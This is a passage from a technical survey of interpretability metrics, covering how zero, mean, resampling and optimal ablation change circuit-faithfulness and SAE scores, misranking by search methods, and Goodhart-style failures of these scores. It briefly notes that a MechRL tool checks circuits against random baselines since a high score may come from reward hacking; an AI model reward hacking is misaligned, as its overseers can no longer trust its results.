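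On IOI in GPT-2 small, for the median component, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 per cent as much as mean ablation and 18 per cent as much as resampling. Its ranking of components by importance was also the closest to that from counterfactual resampling, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation and 0.83 for both mean ablation and random resampling.

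Li and Janson conclude that all the extra damage is spoofing, since a constant reveals nothing about the prompt. A constant can't distinguish one prompt from another, but it can still carry information that every prompt in the task shares, such as that the next word is a name. Optimal ablation may leave that information in place, as mean ablation does. In the worked example, the two methods give identical scores if the loss is squared error. B and C together contribute 3 on the prompt and 1 on the counterfactual, and the best constant replacement for their sum is 2, which is also the mean of 3 and 1.

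Li and Janson's second argument uses circuits that people found by hand. Under mean ablation, resampling and counterfactual resampling, automated search found IOI circuits that were smaller than the handmade one and had about 85 per cent less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation because the handmade circuit came from careful study of the model. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the handmade circuit is roughly right, which a faithfulness score should help to establish.

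Results from Mueller and colleagues suggest that which circuits score as most faithful depends on the ablation used in the test. They ran one search method with three ablations and scored all the resulting circuits by counterfactual resampling. For IOI in GPT-2, the average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.03 for circuits found with counterfactual resampling, 0.29 for those found with mean ablation and 0.30 for those found with optimal ablation. They expected this because only the first group was found with the same ablation used for scoring.

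They also had a small model with a known IOI circuit built into it, so they could check each method's ranking of edges without ablating anything. Counterfactual resampling scored 0.73, mean ablation 0.78 and optimal ablation 0.77 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). These differences are small and come from one model, and to save computation they fitted the constants for optimal ablation before the search, although Li and Janson recommend fitting them during it. Still, counterfactual resampling lost its large advantage when the test no longer used it.

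### When the ablations disagree, and when they don't

The replacement value can determine whether a connection seems to exist. A hobbyist trained a TopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a latent that fires when a word or phrase repeats. Zero-ablating one attention head in that layer reduced the latent's activity by 57 per cent, so the head seemed to drive the latent. But mean-ablating the same head raised the latent's activity by 7 per cent, and ablating any other head in the layer did not reduce it much.

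The model had probably never received an output of exactly zero from that head, so some of the 57 per cent was likely a reaction to an unfamiliar input. But the mean-ablation result does not show that the head is unimportant. The averages came from the same 2,000 prompts as the test, all of which contained a repeated token. If the head sends much the same "this is a repeat" signal on each of them, averaging could have preserved it. Taking the mean over ordinary text would help to settle this. The experiment also covered only one layer and did not include resampling ablation.

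In other experiments the ablations agree closely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) ablated circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy lost under zero ablation had a correlation of 0.97 with the accuracy lost under mean ablation. For circuits of single neurons the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how the neurons were chosen. The paper's main conclusions held under both ablations. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples to give sums that are one too high. Ablating a few heads completely restored ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value from a matching prompt.

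Both of these experiments ablated the parts that researchers thought important and left the rest of the model running. A faithfulness test keeps those parts and may ablate nearly everything else, so small distortions in each ablated part are more likely to add up. Similar results from different ablation methods when researchers break a circuit are therefore only weak evidence that the methods would give the same faithfulness score.

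How much the choice of ablation matters also depends on how researchers use the ablations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads, which take over when the heads that normally do a task fail. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60 at identifying backups under zero ablation, 0.75 under mean ablation and 0.69 under resampling, where 0.5 is chance. A ranking method designed to find backups scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under all three and under random noise.

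### The same problem in the loss-recovered score for SAEs

The loss-recovered score also depends on an ablation, because it compares the language model's prediction loss on the SAE's reconstructions with two reference points:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

This is normalized faithfulness with the SAE in place of the circuit. L_ablated is the loss after ablating the whole activation at that layer, usually by setting it to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues) and *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) all define it this way.

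Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the loss with the SAE is 3.2. Replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss to 10, while replacing it with its mean raises it to 5. The score is then

zero ablation: (10 − 3.2) / (10 − 3.0) = 97%

mean ablation: (5 − 3.2) / (5 − 3.0) = 90%

The zero baseline is easy to beat. An SAE that ignored its input and always returned the mean activation would have a loss of 5, so it would recover 71 per cent of the loss relative to the zero baseline. It would score 0 with a mean baseline, as it does on explained variance.

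Within one layer of one model, changing the baseline can't change which SAE ranks higher, because every SAE has the same reference points. It does change the gap between their scores. A second SAE with a loss of 3.4 would score 94 per cent against zero ablation and 80 per cent against mean ablation. Comparisons between layers or models are less reliable, since zeroing one layer may do far more damage than zeroing another. Reporting the increase in loss directly, 0.2 and 0.4 in this example, requires no ablation baseline.

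### Does each ablation test a different claim?

Miller and colleagues largely hold that none of the ablations is wrong, because each tests a different claim. They recommend zero ablation to someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to someone who takes that behavior as given.

Their best evidence comes from Tracr, a tool that compiles a simple program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know exactly how the transformer works. One program computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. In its transformer, one edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge. Resampling replaces each position with an identical one, so the circuit can leave the edge out.

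Earlier researchers defined the correct circuit with zero ablation but searched for it with resampling ablation, and three search algorithms seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit with resampling ablation and made all three algorithms work on edges, after which each algorithm found the circuit perfectly. Both versions of the circuit describe the transformer accurately, and the disagreement came entirely from the definition of the task.

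The reply is convincing for Tracr but weaker for trained language models. Zero ablation tests the claim that a circuit can produce the behaviour from scratch, but damage from abnormal inputs also affects the result. Replacing activations with their average over ordinary web text would also remove the signal that the next word is a name, probably with less disruption. Two ablations can therefore test nearly the same claim, and one can test it better.

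Li and Janson argue that the best question to ask about a component's importance is how well the model could do without it. This question is useful for deciding whether a component carries information that the task needs. It is less suitable for studying the mechanism that all the prompts in a task share, because the best constant to replace the component's output may supply that mechanism's output.

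Researchers may also choose an ablation that makes their circuit look better than it is. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that patching between paired prompts made good scores much easier to get but produced unsatisfying circuits. In one task, the model must track whether a variable in a Python program is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so patching did not test the part of the circuit that copies the name. Like B in the worked example, that part contributes the same amount on the prompt and its counterfactual.

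The same paper used mean ablation instead, on the grounds that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look too good. This reasoning seems plausible for prediction loss but less safe for logit differences, since the IOI circuit scored well over 100 per cent when Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the edges outside it.

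Some of the choices do not correspond to different claims. The IOI score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and rose again when percentages were calculated before averaging, but nobody changes either of these to study a different mechanism. The reply also assumes that researchers state which claim they are testing, but *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference dataset implicit.

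## Choosing among circuits by faithfulness

Researchers use faithfulness scores to find circuits as well as to test them. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between its components, too many to check by hand, so algorithms search for a small set of edges with a good score. Searching makes flaws in the score more harmful. An unsuitable ablation can give a hand-built circuit a misleading score, but a search compares thousands of circuits and may return one that scores well because of the flaw.

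### How the searches work

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. For each edge, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt and deletes the edge permanently if

KL(model, circuit without the edge) − KL(model, circuit with the edge) < τ

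In ACDC, a higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. On the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP), from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates every edge's effect at once from gradients:

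EAP score = (corrupted activation − normal activation) · gradient of the metric

EAP keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. The estimate fails where the metric is flat. Suppose the metric equals an activation a up to a maximum of 1, and a is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so the EAP score is also zero.

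EAP-IG, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), averages the gradient along the path from the corrupted input to the normal one. In this example the gradient is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so EAP-IG gives the correct score, −3 × 1/3 = −1.

EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been ablated, so its gradient there is zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) considers it an advantage of EAP-IG that it can use KL divergence, since the method then "optimizes directly for the quantity by which circuits are subsequently judged". This is an advantage only if a low divergence identifies the right circuit.

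Mask optimization methods such as Edge-SP give every edge a number between 0 (use the replacement activation) and 1 (use the normal one). They use gradient descent to adjust all the numbers together, minimizing the KL divergence plus a penalty for keeping edges, and then round each number to 0 or 1.

Conmy and colleagues found that after they reset a network's weights, mask optimization could still improve its score, especially with zero ablation. They took this as a sign that mask optimization is more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist. They also found that searches optimizing a single metric tend to miss components that work against the right answer. On the IOI task, searches for a high logit difference never found the heads that lower it, and searches for a low KL divergence found them only at very small thresholds.

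### Cancellation

Ablating everything outside a circuit can hide large errors that cancel out. For example, if a circuit contributes 5 to the logit difference and two parts outside it contribute +4 and −4, ablating both parts leaves the logit difference unchanged.

| Parts ablated | Logit difference | Plain ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100% |
| X and Y | 5 | 100% |
| X only | 1 | 20% |
| Y only | 9 | 180% |

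The usual test ablates X and Y together. Their effects cancel on this prompt, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful. But on another prompt Y might contribute −1, making the model's logit difference 8 while the circuit's is still 5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts two such parts as important whenever neither can be removed alone.

Cancellation causes errors more easily in some search methods than in others. EAP would give both X and Y large scores and keep them. Mask optimization evaluates only their combined effect, so it can shrink both at the same rate without changing the output, and doing so lowers the penalty on edges.

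Testing one edge at a time protects ACDC in this example, but not always. Suppose one edge contributes −4 and eight others contribute +0.5 each. The error is the size of the shift in the output, and the threshold is 0.6. If ACDC tests the eight small edges first, it deletes them all, because each deletion adds only 0.5 to the error. The error is now 4, and ACDC then deletes the −4 edge because that brings the error back to zero. It has removed nine edges that affect the output and still has a perfect score. If ACDC tests the −4 edge first, it keeps that edge, deletes the other eight and ends with an error of 4. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order of testing changed ACDC's results, though they do not attribute it to cancellation.

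### How often the score picks the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the higher-scoring of two circuits is the worse one. Of its 14 tasks, four had published circuits in pretrained models: IOI, Greater-Than, completing Python documentation and predicting the letters of an acronym. The other ten came from InterpBench, a set of partly synthetic transformers with known circuits.

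They measured two things for each circuit:

- **Validation faithfulness** is the KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. They computed it under resampling, mean and zero ablation.
- **Held-out agreement** is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's answers, always under resampling. For Greater-Than, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a valid later year.

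Geng and colleagues paired circuits of the same size. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness has the lower held-out agreement.

They began without any search algorithm. They took the known circuits and swapped some of their edges for edges outside, from a single edge to 75 per cent of the circuit. (For acronyms, they swapped whole attention heads.) These are the misranking rates among the altered circuits for the four pretrained-model tasks:

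| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, choosing circuits by faithfulness under zero ablation was worse than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit's held-out performance was on average 25.5 percentage points below the other circuit's.

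Geng and colleagues then ran each of four search methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits that each method found. The rates for the same four tasks were:

| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| All four pooled | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |

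Misranking was about three times as common under resampling as among the altered circuits, probably because circuits from the same method tend to be similar in quality, which makes them harder to rank. EAP-IG had the highest misranking rate under resampling, although its circuits were very good, averaging 98 per cent agreement on IOI.

The pooled rates on InterpBench were lower, at 8.7, 12.0 and 28.9 per cent, but this does not mean the score works better there. On several of its tasks, every circuit that EAP-IG found agreed with the model on all the held-out answers. These ties lower the rates because they stay in the total but cannot count as misrankings.

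Changing the metric did not help much. Under resampling, the logit difference misranked 16.4 per cent of pairs on the four pretrained-model tasks, and a similar measure based on probabilities misranked 17.6 per cent. Across the three ablations, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, so agreement between metrics is not a reliable safeguard.

### How serious is the misranking?

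Under resampling, most of the losses were small, with a median of 0.67 percentage points in the misranked pairs from the pretrained-model tasks. On three of the four tasks, each circuit gave only 300 held-out answers (100 prompts, each with three replacement prompts), so a loss of 0.67 points is two answers. A different set of prompts could easily reverse a difference that small, so some misranking would occur even if faithfulness and agreement measured the same thing.

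Large losses are rarer. Of the 5,316 pairs of search results, the better-scoring circuit was worse by at least 5 points in 36 (0.7 per cent) under resampling, 136 (2.6 per cent) under mean ablation and 506 (9.5 per cent) under zero ablation. Someone choosing the best of 30 circuits cares more about the quality of the top scorer, which these pairwise figures measure only indirectly.

Another objection is that the two measures can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 55 per cent and "John" 45 per cent, circuit A gives them 49 and 51 per cent, and circuit B gives them 95 and 5 per cent. A has a KL divergence of only 0.007 but the wrong top answer, while B has the right answer but a divergence of 0.69. A is arguably the better account of the model. Geng and colleagues accept that this can happen but argue that the size of the losses is what matters. This is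 convincing for zero ablation but much less so for resampling, where the typical loss is two answers.

The held-out measure is also biased. It uses resampling, so it should agree more often with faithfulness under resampling than with faithfulness under mean or zero ablation, whichever ablation is really best. Some of the rise from 18.0 to 41.2 per cent may come from this bias. Geng and colleagues defend the measure by pointing out that the known InterpBench circuits score between 97 and 100 per cent on it, and that scores generally fall as they replace more of a circuit. But the published circuit for Python documentation scores only 34 per cent, so at least one of the two, the measure or the published circuit, is wrong on that task.

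The InterpBench results give better evidence against zero ablation because the correct circuit is known. On one task, Geng and colleagues made 30 circuits by replacing 75 per cent of the correct circuit's edges. These circuits matched the model on only 11 per cent of answers on average, yet under zero ablation all 30 had higher faithfulness than the correct circuit. This result does not depend on small differences in held-out agreement, but it could partly reflect how the correct circuit is defined, since zero ablation also deletes constant signals that a circuit defined by resampling may leave out.

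### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to context distortion. A circuit's components still receive signals from outside it, and ablation changes those signals, so the test measures how the circuit behaves in an altered model.

For example, suppose head A contributes 5s to the logit difference, where s is an outside signal that equals 1 on every normal prompt, and head B always contributes 2. The full model's logit difference is 7, mostly from A. Under zero ablation s is 0, so A contributes nothing, and a circuit containing only B looks more faithful than one containing only A. Under resampling s stays at 1, so the circuit containing only A looks more faithful.

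To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the worse circuit trailed by at least 0.5 points. They restored some of the outside signals to their values in the normal run, without changing either circuit. They tried up to 50 random sets of signals for each pair. For 96 pairs, at least one set corrected the ranking on both the validation and the held-out prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the signal groups was enough, typically the outside inputs to a single component.

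The result shows that rankings can depend on a few signals from outside the circuit, even under resampling, where 49 of 50 cases reversed. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors, because with up to 50 attempts per pair, some restorations might reverse a close ranking by chance. It would help to know how often the same procedure reverses pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new score, because a restored signal may give a circuit information it could not compute itself.

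If a circuit depends heavily on an outside signal, one could also argue that the source of that signal belongs in the circuit. In the example, a circuit containing A and the source of s would pass under all three ablations, while A alone is an incomplete explanation.

### Readable circuits that the model does not use

A search can also find a circuit that is easy to understand but works differently from the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes transformers trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, which leaves far fewer connections to study. The researchers then pruned these models to small circuits for particular tasks. They acknowledge that the circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations wherever the proposed explanation implies the change should not matter.

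A researcher who later replicated the work on small models confirmed that weight-sparse models usually gave smaller circuits than ordinary ones, and that the circuits looked interpretable. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, instead of "he" and "she". This circuit had about 30 nodes and was over 95 per cent accurate, while the circuit for the normal pronouns had about 10 nodes.

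Some components also changed roles. In one pruned circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but its activity in the full model did not predict whether a sentence was a question. In another, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes in that head were nearly inactive except on names.

Pruning also found circuits that used a different strategy from the full model. In a simplified IOI task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the gender of the first of two names. The training prompts always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. The full model was right on 81 per cent of prompts where both names had the same gender, so it was not relying on this shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss on the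 training prompts, but many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when both names had the same gender.

These failures have different remedies. The pruning rewarded correct answers to the chosen task, whether or not the full model gave them. Rewarding agreement with the full model would rule out the nonsense circuit, because the model does not write "is" after male names. The gender shortcut gives the same answers as the model on every training prompt, so ruling it out would also require prompts on which their answers differ.

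The replication is only partial evidence against the original circuits, because it mostly used zero ablation where the original work used mean ablation. Zero ablation gave smaller circuits, but the replicator later suspected that mean ablation might have been more faithful, with about 100 more nodes in the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. The criticism also concerns the pruning method, and weight-sparse training could still be useful with a better one.

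### Ablating random or adversarial subsets

One remedy for cancellation is to ablate many random subsets of the components outside the circuit. In the example with X and Y, a random subset includes exactly one of them half the time, and ablating it shifts the output by 4.

Testing random subsets can miss rare failures. If an error appears only when ten particular parts are ablated and ten others are kept, about one random subset in a million will produce it. An adversarial test instead uses gradients to look for the most damaging combination.

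Bushnaq and colleagues use both tests to train a decomposition of a small language model's weights. The decomposition splits the weight matrices into about 10,000 working parts, about 205 of which matter for an average token. Training penalizes changes in the model's output when the other parts are fully or partly ablated, in random or adversarial combinations.

They set this strict requirement because a lookup table would pass a test that only ablated everything else together. Someone could build a separate part for each training prompt that reproduces the model's answer to it. Each part would look perfectly faithful on its own prompt with the rest removed, but the parts would reveal nothing about how the model works. Leaving other parts on would expose the problem, because they would interfere with the answer.

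The resulting decomposition is only moderately robust. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is achievable, though they would not want an explanation to survive every possible attack.

A powerful adversary can break a good explanation by combining tiny effects. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant parts each shift the logit difference by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Ablating a random selection would typically shift it by about 0.5, but an adversary could shift it by 50 by ablating only the 5,000 that push it up. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same choices across a batch of inputs when they evaluate the decomposition, so it cannot exploit each input's noise separately. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, but suggest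 requiring it for the ablations researchers are likely to perform.

### Looking at the worst inputs

An average can hide prompts on which a circuit fails badly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso compared three published circuits with their models on a million combinations of prompt and replacement prompt. They found these KL divergences:

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
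|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI prompts often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, so components outside the circuit may activate in those contexts. For Python documentation, seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the original prompt did not contain it.

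A large divergence does not always mean that the circuit has failed. The Greater-Than circuit gave the same top answer as the model in all ten of its worst cases. In most of these, the original prompt had a late year such as 94, which leaves only five valid answers, and the replacement prompt ended in 01, which allows almost any. Even a small influence from the replacement prompt then spreads probability over many invalid years. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the replacement prompt differ from the original in every detail, whereas the usual IOI test changes only the names. A circuit meant to explain only how the model handles names could fail this harder test and still be correct.

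Testing the extremes requires many prompts. By their calculation, about 1,000 independent samples are enough to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile with 95 per cent confidence. A limit on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9 per cent confidence and a tighter margin, takes about 31,000. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of prompt the researcher includes. It would expose the gender shortcut if some prompts had two names of the same gender, but it would miss X and Y if they cancelled each other out on every prompt.

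### Completeness, necessity and fair baselines

Completeness and necessity tests ablate the circuit. If the model still gives the right answer, it has another way to produce that answer. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons alone gave "eat" 95 per cent of its original probability. With those neurons ablated, the rest of the model still gave it 20 per cent, which a faithfulness test alone would not have shown.

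A necessity test could also catch the gender shortcut. If the full model does not rely on the shortcut, ablating the shortcut's components should leave most of the model's accuracy intact. But the test would not catch X and Y, because ablating the circuit leaves +4 and −4, which sum to zero, as if nothing useful remained.

A correct circuit can also fail a necessity test if a backup head takes over during the ablation. If a circuit includes a component that every task needs, it will pass even if the rest of the circuit is wrong, because ablating that component destroys the behaviour.

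Some researchers also compare a circuit with random ones of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did this for 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets each, and every circuit scored higher than all of its random sets. *MechRL* (2026) includes a similar check because a high-scoring circuit may result from reward hacking. But this baseline is easy to beat, since nobody has optimized the random edges for the score. A circuit that relied on cancellation would probably beat it too.

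A fairer baseline is to run the same search on a target that has no real circuit, such as a reset network or the nonsense pronoun task. The circuit found for the real pronouns has about 10 nodes, compared with about 30 for the nonsense ones, which is some evidence that the model contains a mechanism for the real task. The size of the nonsense circuit also shows how much the search can achieve without such a mechanism.

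*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, runs six kinds of check, partly because a single faithfulness metric can reverse the ranking of methods. One check, stability, measures whether the search finds similar circuits from different samples of the data. A similar check across repeated runs would have exposed the gender shortcut, which only some pruning runs found. A stability check can wrongly reject a circuit when the model has two equally good routes to the answer and the search finds different ones from different samples. It also misses any mistake the search makes consistently, so a circuit that omits X and Y on every run would pass.

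## Which failures are extremal and which are causal

No published work appears to sort the failures of SAE and circuit scores into the four Goodhart types. The classifications below are therefore inferences from other people's experiments, and the experimenters may disagree with them. The nearest precedent is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which goes through all four types for reward models and treats causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional. Its example is a reward model that scores long answers higher because informative answers tend to be long. Optimizing against that model produces longer answers that are no better.

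Some interpretability papers use related language. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) calls autointerp "a clean example" of Goodhart's law and attributes this to the narrow range of descriptions that the scoring rewards. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SAEs with too low an L0 as cheating and Matching Pursuit SAEs as overfitting. Chanin and colleagues write that optimizing for sparsity causes absorption, but they mean only that the penalty produces absorption, which would also be true of an extremal failure.

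### Does training select or intervene?

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting from existing candidates from intervening to change something, which makes the labels harder to apply. Regressional and extremal failures need only selection, while causal failures need an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a case that looks causal but is not, in which a score has several causes and the goal is related to only some of them. Selecting on that score makes a regressional failure worse, or produces an extremal one if a cause unrelated to the goal behaves differently at high values. The failure is causal only if someone acts on that unrelated cause.

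Training an SAE is more usefully described as intervention than as selection, because a trained SAE does not come from an existing population in which score and quality were known to be correlated. Training changes the weights in whatever direction improves the loss, whether or not the change has anything to do with features. It could also count as selecting one setting of the weights from all possible settings, but then no failure of a trained SAE would be causal.

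As with the hollow tests discussed earlier, a failure is causal if the harmful change improves the score at ordinary values, and extremal if there is a safe range where the change does not improve the score. *Embedded Agency* likewise notes that typical outputs avoid extremal failures.

This rule tends to label failures as causal, since some bad change will raise almost any imperfect score. The rule is informative only if the optimizer would plausibly make that change.

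### Too few active latents, and too few latents

The clearest extremal failure comes from treating sparsity as the score and lowering an SAE's L0 below the true L0. On the synthetic data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, lowering the SAE's L0 towards 11 improves its features, but lowering it further makes them much worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged over five training runs and found that the decoder directions overlapped least at an L0 of 11, so noise is not responsible.

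The deciding test is to mix correlated features into the latents by hand. This improves reconstruction at an L0 of 5, but should worsen it at an L0 of 11, because training at that L0 finds the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it regardless of how it is initialized.

A language model may not have one clear turning point. The overlap between decoder directions had a clear minimum on layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, but on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. If different latents need different L0 values, that would blur the turning point without removing it. On synthetic data, JumpReLU SAEs stayed near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty weights.

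Hedging in a narrow SAE comes from a similar shortage, but it is harder to call extremal. In the earlier example, tilting the "dog" latent cut the average squared error by 0.062. If the SAE's other latents handle separate directions, the tilt lowers the error by the same amount whether the rest of the SAE is good or bad. The tilt therefore improves the score even when the score is in its ordinary range, which makes the failure causal.

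There may be a safe range, since tilting the latents would have no benefit in a wide enough SAE, but it is not much use as a remedy. An SAE for a language model is unlikely ever to be that wide, and extra latents can cause absorption instead.

### Matching Pursuit

Matching Pursuit could be called an extremal failure because its encoder can exploit far more accidental overlaps between directions than an ordinary encoder can. It may therefore lie outside the range where better reconstruction meant better features.

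Chanin's post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (2026) describes an encoder that makes a first guess at the latents and then corrects it using the part of the activation that the guess failed to reconstruct. On SynthSAEBench, one correction gave the best results. With more than three, explained variance was higher but the latents no longer tracked the true features well. If an ordinary encoder counts as making no corrections, quality rises and then falls as the encoder gets stronger. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the post presents it as an impression from follow-up runs and the encoder is not Matching Pursuit.

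The extremal label fits comparisons between designs less well. Matryoshka SAEs had poor reconstruction but the best features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that this pattern persisted when they varied the features' correlations, firing rates and hierarchy. If reconstruction did not track feature quality among ordinary designs, Matching Pursuit did not break a relationship that had held before.

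Manheim and Garrabrant's extra cause fits this case better. Explained variance depends on both the features and the strength of the encoder, so choosing the design with the best reconstruction partly selects for a strong encoder. This is a regressional failure, even though the error repeats with every measurement.

A cleaner test would pair a dictionary of true features with progressively stronger encoders. If firing F1 fell from the first increase in encoder strength onwards while explained variance rose, the failure would be causal. If F1 rose before falling, that would support the extremal label.

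### Absorption

Under an L1 penalty, absorption lowers the training loss however small the penalty's weight. In the earlier calculation, every step towards absorption reduced the penalty without worsening reconstruction.

In their experiment with four features, Chanin and colleagues gave the sparsity penalty a weight of only 0.00003. The child feature fired on 5 per cent of inputs, so complete absorption reduced the average loss by at most 0.05 × 0.00003, or 0.0000015. Training still produced the absorbed solution. Someone could also make the change by hand in any SAE with a parent and child latent, and it would lower L0 without affecting reconstruction, so the failure is causal.

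In Dvořák's measurements on Gemma Scope, the absorption rate fell as L0 rose. This seems to suggest the opposite, but a lower rate does not show that training no longer rewards absorption, and the metric misses partial absorption. Chanin and colleagues also concluded that changing the size or sparsity is unlikely to be enough to solve absorption.

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs pose a more serious problem for classifying absorption as a causal failure. Absorption may help these SAEs only when they have too few active latents, which would make the failure extremal. The absorption found in TopK SAEs on Llama doesn't settle the question, because those SAEs may have had too few active latents.

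### Dead latents

The dead-latent count is easy to game by raising the encoder biases until each dead latent fires once. This works as well on an SAE with 50 dead latents as on one with 5,000, so the failure is causal.

The verdict depends on the dead-latent count being only a symptom. That is not quite right, because a latent that never fires can't represent anything, so an autoencoder needs some live latents to have good ones. A lower count can also come with real improvement, as it did when Simon and colleagues centred the activations. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, centring acts on a shared cause of the score and the goal.

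The label therefore depends on how someone lowered the count. Resetting a dead latent falls between raising its bias and centring, because the latent fires immediately but may not learn anything. Rescaling the activations of the protein model ESM3 may be a real example of the causal failure, since it reduced the number of dead latents but the SAE captured fewer biological concepts. But the rescaling could have harmed the features in another way that outweighed the benefit of more live latents.

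### High autointerp scores without learned features

Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on random transformers can get high autointerp scores, apparently because regularities in text make their latents easy to describe. This shows that autointerp was a poor measure of learned computation from the start. The result resembles a causal Goodhart failure because something other than learned computation raises the score. But Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimization brings about, and Heap and colleagues did not optimize the score.

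A causal failure would occur if a designer replaced an SAE's latents with easily described latents for single words to raise the SAE's average score. The score would tend to rise from the first replacement.

Vague descriptions are another bypass. Suppose ten latents fire on ten branches of medicine and the explainer describes each as "medical terms". Every description scores well against random passages, but a reader can't tell which latent it belongs to. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* reports that 82.1 per cent of the descriptions in its corpus collided in this way. Human experts wrote them, so the problem exists even without optimization. The paper predicts that automated descriptions will be at least as bad, but does not test this.

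Whether single-word latents are a failure at all depends on the goal, since they may correctly describe what information an activation contains.

### Noisy scores and reversed scores

Some of the problems Chanin found in SAEBench are regressional. The rank correlation between different scores was 0.44 across four SAEs that differed greatly in design or sparsity, but only 0.08 across four close variants of one design. The noise probably stays about the same size while the differences in quality shrink, so choosing the top variant mostly selects noise. Averaging over repeated runs should help.

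SCR after deleting 500 latents fails differently. Even among ordinary trained SAEs, it tended to be higher when the latent directions were less accurate, so it was already not a useful measure of quality.

SCR's failure with ten deleted latents is a better candidate for an extremal one. SCR tracked directional accuracy among the trained SAEs, but some of them scored higher than the perfect SAE. The score may therefore track quality up to the level that current SAEs reach, then stop tracking it at some point beyond that. This is a guess, because there was only one perfect SAE to compare.

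### Cancellation in circuit search

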